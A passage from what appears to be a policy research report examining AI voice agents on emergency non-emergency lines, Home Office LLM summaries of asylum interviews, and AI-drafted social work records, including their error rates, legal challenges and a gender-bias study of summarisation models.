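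| Arlington County, Virginia | May 2024 to February 2025 | 74,601 automated interactions, about 285 a day | Kane |
| Monterey County, California | April 2024 | 2,920 of 9,635 ended without a call-taker | NTIA |
| Jefferson County, Colorado | As of March 2025 | Up to 40% of calls on administrative lines | CISA |
| Grant County, Washington | As of October 2024 | About 75–80% of non-emergency calls automated | SNO911 |

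The available figures for Port Angeles come from the vendor, Aurelian, which says its agent handled more than 5,000 calls in two months and resolved 65 percent of them without a person. El Paso, Kitsap and Westcomm do not appear to have published comparable counts.

A high share of calls handled without a transfer is not necessarily a good result, since an agent that never transferred anybody would score 100 percent. It is also hard to tell what caused a fall in call volume. Arlington received 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. Kane credits AI, but the county had also hired a contractor to take notifications about towed cars, and those notifications had generated more than 19,000 entries in its dispatch system in 2022.

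None of the agencies in the table appears to have published an audit of missed emergencies. The figures from the Snohomish storm come closest, but they show only that Ava flagged about 6 percent of calls. Judging its performance would require knowing how many of the 149 flagged calls were false alarms and how many of the other 2,350 or so were emergencies. The Copenhagen trial counted both kinds of error.

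Agencies can reply that the alternative was often a recorded message asking people to hold. Callers to the Willamette Valley centre's non-emergency lines waited up to 25 minutes, and those in Snohomish could wait 10 to 15. Nobody assessed them while they waited, so an agent that answers immediately and catches most emergencies may be safer than the queue, even if a dispatcher would have caught more. This is a strong argument for using Ava during a storm.

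The argument is weaker in Kitsap. Before the county opened its non-emergency line in May 2026, every call went to 911, according to Bainbridge Review's *Kitsap 911 adds AI non-emergency line* (2026). The new line's listed uses include "suspicious circumstances", which can involve a burglar. A resident who reports them there now speaks first to software instead of a trained call-taker. The county expects 911 callers to benefit because call-takers will have more time for them. That is plausible, but the risk falls on residents who call the non-emergency line.

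The agency could easily audit the agent by having experienced dispatchers listen to a random sample of the calls it finished alone. If they found no missed emergencies in 3,000 calls, the true rate would very probably be below one in 1,000. That could still mean up to 200 missed emergencies in 200,000 calls, so the agency should also check how many callers dialled 911 or arrived at a hospital within a few hours of the call.

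### Tests of language models on triage

Researchers have begun testing LLMs on real triage records, but most of these records come from hospitals. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, used the records of all 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. The models received each patient's complaints, vital signs and other notes, and rated the patient's urgency on the five-level Emergency Severity Index. The researchers compared these ratings with those given by specialised nurses.

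The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The weighting squares the distance between ratings, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. Scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only a prompt that led the model through the assessment step by step reached the top of this range, close to the agreement that other studies report between human raters. The prompt seemed to matter more than the choice of model, so whoever writes it has considerable influence over who has to wait for help.

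Three of the other results matter more for voice agents:

- The models agreed poorly with the nurses on whether a patient belonged in the emergency department or an urgent care practice, with a kappa of 0.30 at most. This choice resembles the one between a dispatcher and a text message.
- Their answers varied substantially in 23 percent of cases when the researchers tested whether they were reproducible.
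- Most models were overconfident. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy ranged from about 10 to 36 percentage points, so a rule to transfer the call whenever the model feels unsure would miss many errors.

Kappa treats undertriage and overtriage alike, so these scores do not give a rate of undertriage. The nurses may also have been wrong in some cases. Newer models will probably do better, but they would need the same kind of test.

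Evidence from dispatch is thinner. *Potential of LLMs in Supporting Call-taking Processes of Emergency Dispatch Centers* (Franke, Reuter-Oppermann and Mentler, 2026) tested GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on transcripts of emergency calls. The models rated how critical each case was using the ABCDE scheme, which checks airway, breathing, circulation, disability (mainly consciousness) and exposure. They performed well without detailed guidelines and better with good ones. The abstract does not include the number of calls, the accuracy or the rate of undertriage. Franke and colleagues urge careful thought about whether such use is justified.

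Neither study tests a voice agent's whole job. In the German hospital, a nurse had already seen the patient and recorded the vital signs. In the dispatch study, the model read a finished transcript. A voice agent has to obtain the facts itself, often from someone who is not the patient. Rating the transcript accurately will not help if the agent did not ask about breathing.

### Why centres adopt the agents anyway

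A survey of 740 emergency communications professionals found that about 42 percent of US emergency centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) gives a higher figure for what seems to be the same survey, probably because "exploring" covers more than "evaluating". The professional association APCO International conducted the survey with RapidSOS, which sells technology to these centres. Neither figure shows how many centres let AI speak to callers, since AI also includes transcription and translation.

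Respondents thought that AI should start with routine tasks, such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. But a dispatcher on the call can notice a bad transcription, while nobody is listening when an AI agent misjudges a caller on the non-emergency line.

Agencies most often cite a shortage of staff as their reason for using voice agents. The New Orleans district says centres across the country face tighter budgets and cannot fill their posts even when they have the money. Snohomish's director, Kurt Mills, says AI will "absolutely not" lead to fewer jobs, while Calderwood expects El Paso to triage calls faster "with less people". Both may be right if centres keep their current dispatchers but stop trying to fill vacancies.

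Portland, Oregon, cut its vacancies from about 33 in 2022 to six, and the average wait on 911 fell from 77 seconds to 18 (OPB, *Portland 911 call wait times improving, audit finds*, 2026). This suggests that recruitment can still work, although in 2023 the city also introduced an automated attendant on its non-emergency line to determine whether callers needed a call-taker (Willamette Week, *AI call taker will begin taking over police non-emergency phone lines*, 2023).

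Staffing also limits how well people can check the agents. Snohomish and El Paso rely on a dispatcher to read what the agent has recorded, but a centre that adopted an agent because it was short of dispatchers may have few available to read these records.

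## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the UK

Caseworkers at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, must read the full transcript of an asylum interview before deciding the claim. Since April 2026, they have also had an LLM's summary of it. In principle, they can check the summary against the transcript, whereas emergency dispatchers seldom have time to replay a call after reading a voice agent's record of it. A second LLM tool, which reached all caseworkers in July 2025, answers their questions about conditions in the applicant's country. The ministry presents both tools as decision support. Whether that description is accurate depends mostly on how caseworkers read a transcript once they have a summary, and the ministry has not published any measurements of this.

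### Where the tools enter a claim

An asylum applicant first has a screening interview and later a much longer "substantive" interview, which is the main chance to explain the claim in detail. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more. A caseworker, who may not have conducted the interview, then grants or refuses protection. Refused applicants can usually appeal to a tribunal.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned from three barristers by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, sets out what an asylum caseworker has to judge. The caseworker first decides whether the applicant probably has a characteristic that attracts persecution, such as a religion or a political opinion, and really fears persecution because of it. If so, the caseworker decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution on return. Few applicants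 can prove what happened to them, so the decision depends heavily on whether the caseworker believes them. The courts expect caseworkers to consider everything material, including small details.

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the finished interview transcript into a short document for the caseworker to read when opening a case or returning to one. A prompt written in advance specifies what the model should extract. The Home Office refuses to publish the prompt, citing cyber security and the risk of abuse.

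Caseworkers type a question into the Asylum Policy Search tool's chat window, and it finds and summarises the relevant parts of the Home Office's country policy notes and its replies to earlier research requests. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) calls the results "summaries of summaries" because the notes already condense other reports. But most of the notes are public, so a caseworker or an applicant's lawyer can check the tool's summaries against them.

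Caseworkers use the policy search before the interview and again when they write the decision. The earlier use receives less attention, but it can affect what evidence the interviewer collects. If the search result leaves out that militias target a particular clan, the interviewer may not ask which clan the applicant belongs to, and that information may then be missing from the interview record and any summary of it.

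### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on small pilots of both tools. Each pilot took place in two decision-making units that happened to be available. Some caseworkers used the tool, a comparison group worked as usual, and both groups logged their own cases.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
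| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers in the comparison group | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged in the comparison group | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Users interviewed | 11 | 10 |

The policy search saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes at the writing stage. The two groups in that pilot had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, so easier cases probably do not explain the saving. The Home Office reports no such check for the summaries, and the caseworkers using them may have had shorter transcripts. All the times were self-reported by people who knew they were testing a tool meant to save time.

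If the 23 minutes saved is 32 percent of the time that reviewing a transcript used to take, caseworkers spent about 72 minutes on the review without the tool (23 ÷ 0.32) and about 49 minutes with it. At 240 words a minute, reading 50 pages of 250 words each takes about 52 minutes. A caseworker with 72 minutes could read a transcript of that length once and reread difficult passages, but one with 49 minutes could not quite finish it. Many transcripts are shorter, so the averages do not show that anyone skipped pages, only that caseworkers with a summary spent about a third less time on the main evidence in the case.

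The time saving could be harmless. Caseworkers told the evaluators that the summary refreshed their memory and oriented them to the basis of the claim. A caseworker who interviewed the applicant three weeks ago may need only a reminder, and people read a story faster when they already know its outline. But caseworkers may also have skimmed the parts of the transcript that the summary seemed to cover. The evaluation relied on surveys and interviews. A log of which pages caseworkers opened, and for how long, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

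The saving is also modest. According to Open Rights Group's legal opinion, 62,171 cases were waiting for a first decision at the end of September 2025. Saving 23 minutes on each would free about 24,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 15 people. The opinion cites a report in The Times that an asylum appeal costs around £4,000. If an hour of a caseworker's time costs £30, a summary saves about £11.50, and one extra appeal in every 350 cases would cancel that saving. The Home Office concluded that the pilots were too small to show whether the tools were worth their cost.

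### What the finding on decision quality can support

In the evaluation, neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse. But during the pilot, technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers did and removed the 9 percent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead without AI. Caseworkers no longer have this safeguard, and the pilot could not show how many of those errors they would have caught themselves.

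The Home Office measured quality by checking a small selection of decisions, called a "dip sample", and recording the results in Calibre, its quality assurance tool. Reviewers sustained a similar proportion of decisions in both groups, and none of the reasons they gave for faulting a decision related to the AI tool. The evaluation does not give the sample size. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and sustained 90 percent in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about seven percentage points either way. A smaller sample would have a wider margin of error and could miss a larger fall in quality.

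A decision based on an incomplete summary can still be well organised, apply the correct legal test and be consistent with the summary. Only a reviewer who goes back to the transcript is likely to find the missing fact, and the evaluation does not record whether the reviewers did so. Open Rights Group's barristers argue that the Home Office should have measured whether the tools picked out the material facts. That would be a better test of the software, but it would not show how caseworkers use it.

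The evaluators looked for over-reliance by interviewing users. None of the 11 people interviewed about the summaries felt that the tool had influenced their decisions, and they said it could not, because it did not replace any stage of the process. This is weak evidence, since nobody can report missing a fact that the summary left out. The answers also fit poorly with the praise for the tool, because a document that orients someone to the basis of a claim must have some influence on how they read the rest.

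The survey received only 26 responses, so the often repeated statistic that 23 percent of users were not fully confident in the summaries represents six caseworkers. Only 42 percent, or 11 people, thought that the summary gave them the right amount of information. But these caseworkers were judging summaries that specialists had already approved, so their doubts give some indication of the problems that remained after the specialists' check.

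Some users complained that the summaries lacked references to the transcript, which made them slower to check. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple. Policy search did better, and users said it gave enough information and references for 82 percent of queries. Two of the 39 people who answered its survey said they were not confident in its accuracy. The evaluation includes no specialist check of its answers, so the pilot produced no error rate for policy search.

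The 9 percent figure also lacks a comparison, because nobody measured how often caseworkers miss things without a summary. The specialists could have marked caseworkers' own notes on the same interviews by the same standard. Open Rights Group's barristers call the figure worryingly high because a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution. It is a good reason to screen the summaries, but it does not show that caseworkers would do better without them.

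### How an omission could damage credibility

In an invented case, a man claims asylum because police in his country detained him for handing out opposition leaflets. At his screening interview, he says the police arrested him in March. At his substantive interview, he describes an arrest in June and three weeks in a cell. Later, on page 38 of the transcript, when asked about his brother, he mentions that officers who came looking for the brother in March took him to the station instead and let him go in the morning.

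The summary reads, "The applicant states that police arrested him in June for distributing opposition leaflets and held him for three weeks." This is accurate. The caseworker sees that the screening record gives March instead, and concludes that the man cannot give a consistent account of the central event in his claim. In the refusal letter, the caseworker writes that the inconsistency damages his credibility. The claim fails on the first question, whether he really holds the opinion and fears persecution for it, so nobody considers the danger of sending him back.

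Page 38 would have explained the two dates. It would also have strengthened his case on the second question, because it suggests that the police knew his family before they caught him with the leaflets.

The caseworker was required to read page 38 of the transcript and may well have done so. But the summary had already given an account of the arrest, and an answer about a brother looked like a side issue. A caseworker without a summary might also have missed the mention of a night in a police station, but would have had more reason to notice it, because they would have had to work out the sequence of events from the transcript.

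References to the transcript would have been of limited help. The sentence about June would have linked to the page where the man describes his arrest that month, and the caseworker would have found it correct. References help people catch inventions and distortions, but an omitted fact has no sentence to attach a reference to. Open Rights Group's barristers suggest a tool that labels the transcript instead of summarising it, for instance by listing every paragraph that mentions torture. A list of every paragraph about contact with the police would probably have led the caseworker to page 38, if the software had recognised a night at the station as relevant.

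The applicant could have corrected the mistake in a few minutes if he had seen the summary. Instead, he learns about the problem with the dates when he reads the refusal, and then has to appeal.

### The legal opinion

The barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, signed their opinion in February 2026, and Open Rights Group published it in March. They accept in a footnote that, from what they know of the tools, caseworkers do not appear to be delegating their decisions or giving up their independent judgement, but they add that this could change depending on how caseworkers use the tools.

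They argue that no problem of missed evidence arises if the caseworker uses the summary as an aid and still properly considers all the source material, including the interview transcript. If the caseworker relies on the summary instead, and it omits something relevant, the decision may be unlawful because the caseworker failed to consider that evidence. This applies even though the software processed the missing passage, because the duty to consider it belongs to the caseworker. The decision could also be unlawful if the summary contained an error that the caseworker relied on as fact.

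The barristers suspect that caseworkers do rely on the summaries, because they find it hard to see how the tool could save time if caseworkers had to check each summary against the whole transcript. This slightly overstates the case, since a summary can also make the full transcript faster to read. But faster reading is less likely to explain a time saving as large as a third.

A separate argument, about fairness, applies however caseworkers use the transcript. The barristers think applicants have a common law right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claim, to know how, and to see the output. They consider the failure to tell applicants likely to be unlawful. The AI summary is a new account of what the applicant said, which may be produced before the caseworker has read anything, and the applicant is best placed to spot its errors. The Home Office could reply that caseworkers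 have always made private notes and nobody expects applicants to approve them, but those notes record the caseworker's own reading of the evidence.

The opinion raises several other objections:

- The Home Office has a duty to make adequate inquiries before adopting the tools. In the barristers' view this includes measuring their error rates, their effect on decisions, any bias, and whether simpler alternatives would work.
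- The European Convention on Human Rights requires a rigorous assessment of whether a person faces torture or inhuman treatment on return. Using error-prone summaries without proper safeguards would probably fall short of this.
- Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and gives people rights to see and correct it. An exemption exists where those rights would prejudice immigration control, but the barristers cannot see how it would apply here.
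- The Home Office has a duty to consider the effect on groups such as ethnic minorities. It says that its equality assessments show compliance, but it had declined to publish them.

There is little evidence on whether the tools are biased. The summary pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality but was too small to test every group. The barristers cite research suggesting that LLMs do worse with cultures that English-language texts seldom describe, and that they can struggle with subtext and with information in the middle of a long document. Asylum interviews involve all three. Both the research and the model family behind the tools date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

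The barristers also assess the tools against the government's *AI Playbook*, under which departments should keep meaningful human control and be open about their use of AI. They doubt that the playbook as a whole legally binds the Home Office, but think it would help a court decide what is reasonable. They had only public information and were writing for a client that campaigns against these tools. A court with the internal records might take a different view.

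### What ministers told Parliament

The government has relied mainly on keeping a human in the loop. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2025), then the minister responsible for asylum, said the tools could not replace any part of the decision. Asked about accuracy, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, repeated the pilot's figures of 9 and 23 percent on 20 April 2026 and said the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods. He gave no newer error rate, and the summaries went into general use a week later.

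Another MP asked what the Home Office was doing to make sure that caseworkers did not receive inaccurate or incomplete summaries. Norris replied on 28 April that caseworkers have to read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted. He said that the summary tool had become operational on 27 April and that its arrangements for evaluation and feedback were "being set out". He did not mention anyone screening summaries before caseworkers saw them.

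The duty to read everything is a safeguard, and the barristers say the legality of the process depends on it. But it does not require caseworkers to compare the summary with the transcript. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, object that how well the output is checked therefore depends on the individual caseworker. They also report that the minister, when asked about training, cited a general course called "AI for all" without giving details of its content or length.

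According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office has confirmed that it did not follow the playbook's principles, and referred to the pilots when explaining why. The pilots finished before the playbook was published in February 2025, but the policy search reached all caseworkers five months after publication and the summaries 14 months after. The timing of the pilots therefore explains very little about why the Home Office did not follow the principles.

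### The tools in everyday use

The summaries arrived later than the January 2026 target reported in Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. The evaluation had recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout, monitoring its accuracy closely in the early stages and evaluating it fully afterwards.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that both tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, which the Home Office accesses through Microsoft's cloud service. The group wants a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but its account draws on ministers' answers and letters and on replies to freedom of information requests. Illingworth (2026) notes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that no published government document names the model. Earlier accounts of the summary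 tool refer to GPT-4, so caseworkers may now be using a different version from the one the specialists tested in 2024.

Specialists no longer screen every summary. They sampled 203 between April and July 2026, and 45 (22 percent) failed a first assessment. At a second stage, they examined 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15 percent of the whole sample, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The second stage covered more summaries than had failed the first, so it was not just a review of those failures. How the two stages relate is unclear.

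Open Rights Group points out that both rates are higher than the pilot's 9 percent. The comparison is not exact, because the Home Office has not published what counts as a failure and may have applied a stricter standard in 2026. If the sample was random, the 15 percent result is also compatible with a true rate of about 10 percent, close to the pilot's, though the 22 percent result is not. Still, neither figure is evidence that the Home Office fixed the tool's problems before giving it to everyone.

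The group also objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3 percent of summaries, based on an estimate of 70,000 cases in the period. That estimate looks high, given that only 62,171 cases were waiting for a first decision the previous autumn. A sample of 203 is large enough to give a rough error rate, whatever share of the total it represents. The more serious problem is that sampling does not protect applicants whose summaries were not checked. If the sample is typical, a specialist would also have failed between one in seven and one in five of those summaries, and the caseworkers reading them will not know which.

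Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing the policy search tool and that caseworkers could report errors to a dedicated inbox. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing was over. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the tool has no quality control comparable to the sampling of summaries.

The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* reports a ruling from the summer of 2026 on the claim of a Moroccan woman who had fled with her child after what she described as a forced child marriage, rape and years of abuse. The Home Office refused her claim by citing country information about Morocco that did not exist, and a senior judge suggested that AI might have invented it. No report so far links the error to the policy search tool, and a caseworker could have used an ordinary chatbot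 or made the mistake without AI. But whoever signed the refusal cannot have read the source it cited, so they did not meet the requirement to read the evidence, whether or not AI was involved.

The overall figures do not show the promised gain in speed either. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group found that the Home Office made about 42 percent fewer first decisions a month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The average time between the substantive interview and the decision rose by 29 percent. Staffing, changes in the law or a different mix of cases could explain this, and decisions might have been slower still without the tools. At most, the figures show that saving an hour of reading per case does little to reduce the backlog when something else is delaying cases.

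The Home Office still does not tell applicants that it uses AI on their claims. Before the rollout, it said in reply to a freedom of information request that it would not tell them because the summary is an extra aid and the caseworker must review the full transcript. Applicants cannot check whether the caseworker has reviewed it. They can obtain the transcript and, as Illingworth points out, correct it, but they cannot see the summary.

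The Home Office could send the summary to applicants along with the transcript. This would take time, and applicants without a lawyer might need a translation and help in responding. Some would change their story, though the caseworker could compare any correction with the recording. But applicants, who know most about the events, would check each summary before the decision, and the Home Office would learn which kinds of facts its prompt tends to leave out.

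## AI-written records in social work and child protection

Social workers have rarely had transcripts of their visits, unlike asylum caseworkers, who can check a summary against the interview transcript. Their own notes, often written up hours later, were usually the only account of what happened, with nothing to check them against. AI transcription tools now record the conversation and draft the notes from it. They also fill in assessment forms and suggest next steps, tasks that used to take a social worker's judgement.

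By August 2025, more than half of England's local authorities were using LLMs to support social workers, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025). One product, Magic Notes, has users in 85 UK councils, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*.

### Why writing the record is part of the judgement

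Suppose a social worker visits Mr Hughes, who is 84 and recently had a fall. She asks whether he can wash and dress himself, and he says, "I manage." His daughter answers the next two questions for him. He is wearing the jumper he wore three weeks ago, with the same stain on it.

After visiting Mr Hughes, the social worker could write "Independent with personal care", which is a fair account of what he told her. Or she could write "Says he manages, but same stained jumper as last visit, and daughter answered for him." Both versions are true, but next week a manager who has never met him will decide how many hours of home care to fund. If she reads the first version, she will have no reason to fund help with washing.

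The social worker has to decide that the jumper matters before she can write the second version. She may decide this only when she reaches the box marked "personal care" and finds that "I manage" does not fit what she saw. Social workers often notice such inconsistencies while writing, so software that writes the first draft saves them work but can also remove a chance to think.

The wording also stays on file. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, notes that care records often span decades and that practitioners cannot realistically read all of them. People have come to avoidable harm because workers did not know about important details in those records. A colleague who takes over Mr Hughes's case in two years may read only the latest assessment and rely on its description of him as "independent with personal care".

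### From recording to assessment in Magic Notes

Magic Notes, made by the British company Beam, records a meeting and produces a transcript, a summary and suggested actions, following prompts that the council has agreed. For the visit to Mr Hughes, the social worker would start the recording on her phone and collect the drafts afterwards.

The transcript is a written version of the recording, and its errors come mostly from misheard speech. Coram (2025), a children's charity, reports that in an early pilot in Kingston, London, the tool repeated information and had trouble with names and background noise. Beam then added features to deal with the noise. Most such errors are harmless, but "I can get up the stairs" and "I can't get up the stairs" sound much alike when a television is on. The transcript also leaves out the jumper, because nobody mentioned it.

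The summary selects from the transcript, with the same risk of omission as an asylum interview summary. When the software fills in a template, it moves from recording to assessing. Under "personal care", it might write "Mr Hughes manages his personal care independently." This turns a claim by Mr Hughes, who may be proud, forgetful or worried about losing his home, into a finding by the council. A careful prompt could instruct the model to attribute every such statement to the speaker, but somebody eventually has to judge the level of need if the form includes a field for it.

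Templates can also lead the model to invent information. If a form has a heading for mental health and the conversation did not cover it, the correct entry is "not discussed". But completed forms usually have something under each heading, so the model may make up an entry.

Suggesting actions goes a step further, because it involves choosing what to do. A list that proposes a grab rail and a falls clinic is useful, and the social worker can delete either item, but she is less likely to notice that help with washing is missing. The council also influences these choices, because its prompts affect what all its social workers see first. Kingston found that even supervision meetings needed more than one template, because managers' meetings with senior staff cover different things from senior staff's meetings with caseworkers.

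The social worker signs off the draft at the last step. According to Newcastle City Council's official description of the tool, staff can review and edit the transcript and summary before copying them into the council's case management system, and the council does not use the output for automated decision-making. Somerset Council similarly promises in *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* that "a human being will always be involved". Both councils describe who acts on the record, but neither addresses who assessed Mr Hughes's ability to wash.

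The social worker was in the room, so she can strike out "independently" and add the jumper. But she may read the draft after four more visits, and it looks complete. She would have had to think back over the visit to fill in a blank form, but with the draft she only has to check whether its sentences are right, and the one about personal care matches what Mr Hughes said.

### What social workers gain

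The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body, published the broadest study of these tools in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. Parker (2026), an associate director at the Institute, reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the interviewees were overwhelmingly enthusiastic about the tools.

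Parker says social workers spend only about 20 percent of their week face to face with the people they support, and documentation takes up much of the rest. Many of those interviewed said the tools freed time for the part of the job they had joined to do. They saw the software as helping their professional practice, whereas the Institute's earlier research on other public-sector technologies had found conflicts with professional expertise.

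Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, evaluated Magic Notes in three English councils between April and September 2024 and reported better direct work with people. They used data and feedback from 91 staff and interviewed 11 of the professionals in depth, six of them social workers with one to six years' experience. In Solihull, a member of the public felt less anxious about an assessment because the practitioner was not taking notes and seemed more present, according to CIPFA's *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council*.

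This benefit directly affects the social worker's judgement. If she is typing, she may not look up in time to see Mr Hughes glance at his daughter before answering. If the tool lets her watch him, she will have better evidence for her assessment than if she had been taking notes. But a sound recording leaves out much of what she sees, so those observations will be in the record only if she adds them.

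Some social workers avoid this problem by dictating their own notes on the way to the next appointment and letting the software tidy them up. The social worker has then already decided that the jumper matters, and said so aloud, before the model writes anything. Tidying dictated notes is decision support in a stronger sense than drafting notes from the conversation, although the same product does both.

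The tools can matter even more to staff who find writing hard. In the Turing evaluation, a neurodivergent practitioner and one whose first language was not English both commended Magic Notes, though two accounts do not show how common the benefit is. A social worker with dyslexia who is excellent with families may spend evenings on forms that a colleague finishes in half an hour, and one with chronic pain in her hands may be unable to type for long. British employers have a legal duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff, and dictation software was a common adjustment long before LLMs. A social worker who keeps her notes short because writing is painful can also record her judgement more fully with these tools.

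Removing the tool from such a worker would therefore be a real loss for her and perhaps for the people she assesses. Helping her check the drafts, for example by having the software read them aloud, would be more sensible than making her type. Like her colleagues, she needs to record her own view of the case before she sees one in the draft.

### How much time the tools save

Most published figures on time saved come from the staff who used the tools. In Kingston, social workers reported spending 50 to 60 percent less time on case notes and assessments, according to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*. The time needed to write up a supervision meeting fell from 40 minutes to less than 10. Staff may overestimate how long a tedious task used to take, but that is unlikely to explain all of a fourfold difference.

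It is harder to tell whether the shorter time includes a proper check. An hour of conversation at 150 words a minute produces a transcript of about 9,000 words, which takes about 38 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Anyone who finishes in under 10 minutes has not read the whole transcript. That may not matter much for supervision, where the manager was present and the notes concern a colleague's workload, but it matters more for an assessment that decides whether Mr Hughes gets help.

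Kingston also reported that the transcripts were more than 96 percent accurate, against a target of 85 percent. If this means that the software got 96 percent of words right, an hour's transcript would contain up to 360 wrong words, most of them trivial. The figure does not include errors in the summary or the assessment, where a correctly transcribed "I manage" can still lead to a wrong finding.

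Participants in the Turing evaluation, however, raised concerns about inaccuracies and assumptions in the tool's output, and correcting them sometimes took a long time. Usage data, feedback and interviews can show whether staff find a tool worthwhile, but not how many errors remain in the records staff have approved.

It is also unclear who will benefit from the time saved. Most of the social workers the Ada researchers spoke to felt they could decide how to use it. One team leader thought this might change if managers responded with larger caseloads or quicker appointments. Solihull council reports that practitioners feel less stressed and can take on more work, and it has set a savings target of £50,000, roughly the cost of employing one social worker for a year. Parker argues that councils should reserve part of the saved time for checking drafts. Otherwise, the tool would give social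 workers a new task without leaving them the time to do it.

### Checking the draft

Social workers in the Ada study reported spending anywhere from a few minutes to hours checking AI-written drafts. Some wanted only a transcript, others used the summaries, and some left the tool off with certain families. Parker says it is unclear how much review the drafts need or how well the current approach works.

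The errors that social workers caught ranged from gibberish in place of names to reports of suicidal ideation where there had been none. A social worker who had just spent an hour with someone would probably notice a false sentence about suicide, because it would be the most alarming thing in the record, but one who skimmed the draft at the end of the day might miss it. Once in the file, the sentence could lead a colleague to make an urgent referral, or a court to doubt whether a mother could safely care for her child. The person it describes might find it years later when asking to see the file.

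Somebody caught these errors, so they are little evidence of how many others went unnoticed. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's conclusion that the tools create "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented in official records." Social workers still take full responsibility for what the tools produce. This seems right for errors they can detect, such as an invented suicidal thought, but less so for an error that no single draft reveals.

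Parker concedes that, despite their mistakes, the drafts may be as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes, or better. Nobody has the evidence to decide this, partly because there used to be no recordings to check the notes against. Councils could now record a sample of visits, have some written up with the tool and some without, and ask experienced social workers to compare the final records with the recordings. The reviewers should also ask the social workers what they saw soon after each visit. Otherwise the comparison would not show whether either kind of record left out things that were seen but not mentioned aloud, such as the jumper.

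Few councils appear to be doing anything so thorough. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the study called their approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Parker attributes this to tight budgets, which encourage short pilots and sometimes pared-down procurement. Councils have no detailed comparison of the products' accuracy or bias. The Institute wants a national centre to test the tools. Social Work Today reports that the Institute also wants councils to say what they hope to achieve before buying a tool.

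Concern has since spread to the family courts, where a social worker may have to defend a sentence that she approved but did not write. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that the tools are already affecting the integrity of written documents and pose significant risks to family justice. According to *AI in social care* (TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, 2026), the two government departments responsible for social care in England published guidance on their position on AI in November 2026, mainly for councils that provide children's and adults' services. The departments describe the guidance as foundational, but many councils had by then been using the tools for more than a year.

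### How gender changes a summary

A social worker cannot detect some errors, such as gender bias, by reading one draft carefully. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested for gender bias using real records of older people receiving care from a London council. The test uses a standard called counterfactual fairness, which a model meets if changing only the person's gender does not change the probability of any possible output.

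The records were "pen portraits" of people's needs, 200 to 500 words long, which social workers had written between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used an LLM, Meta's Llama 3, to correct the spelling and then to produce a second version of each portrait with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". A check confirmed that both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words per sentence, not counting gendered words. Rickman left out portraits that mentioned domestic violence and those that would not make sense after a swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

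Four models then summarised both versions. Two were LLMs from 2024, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma (7 billion). The other two, BART and T5, were models from 2019 that served as benchmarks. Each model wrote summaries at six length settings, making 29,616 in total. Since both versions used the same words about health and care, any consistent difference between the summaries of men and women had to come from the models.

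Rickman counted words on four themes. The table gives the totals for the two newer models, with 3,702 summaries behind each figure.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
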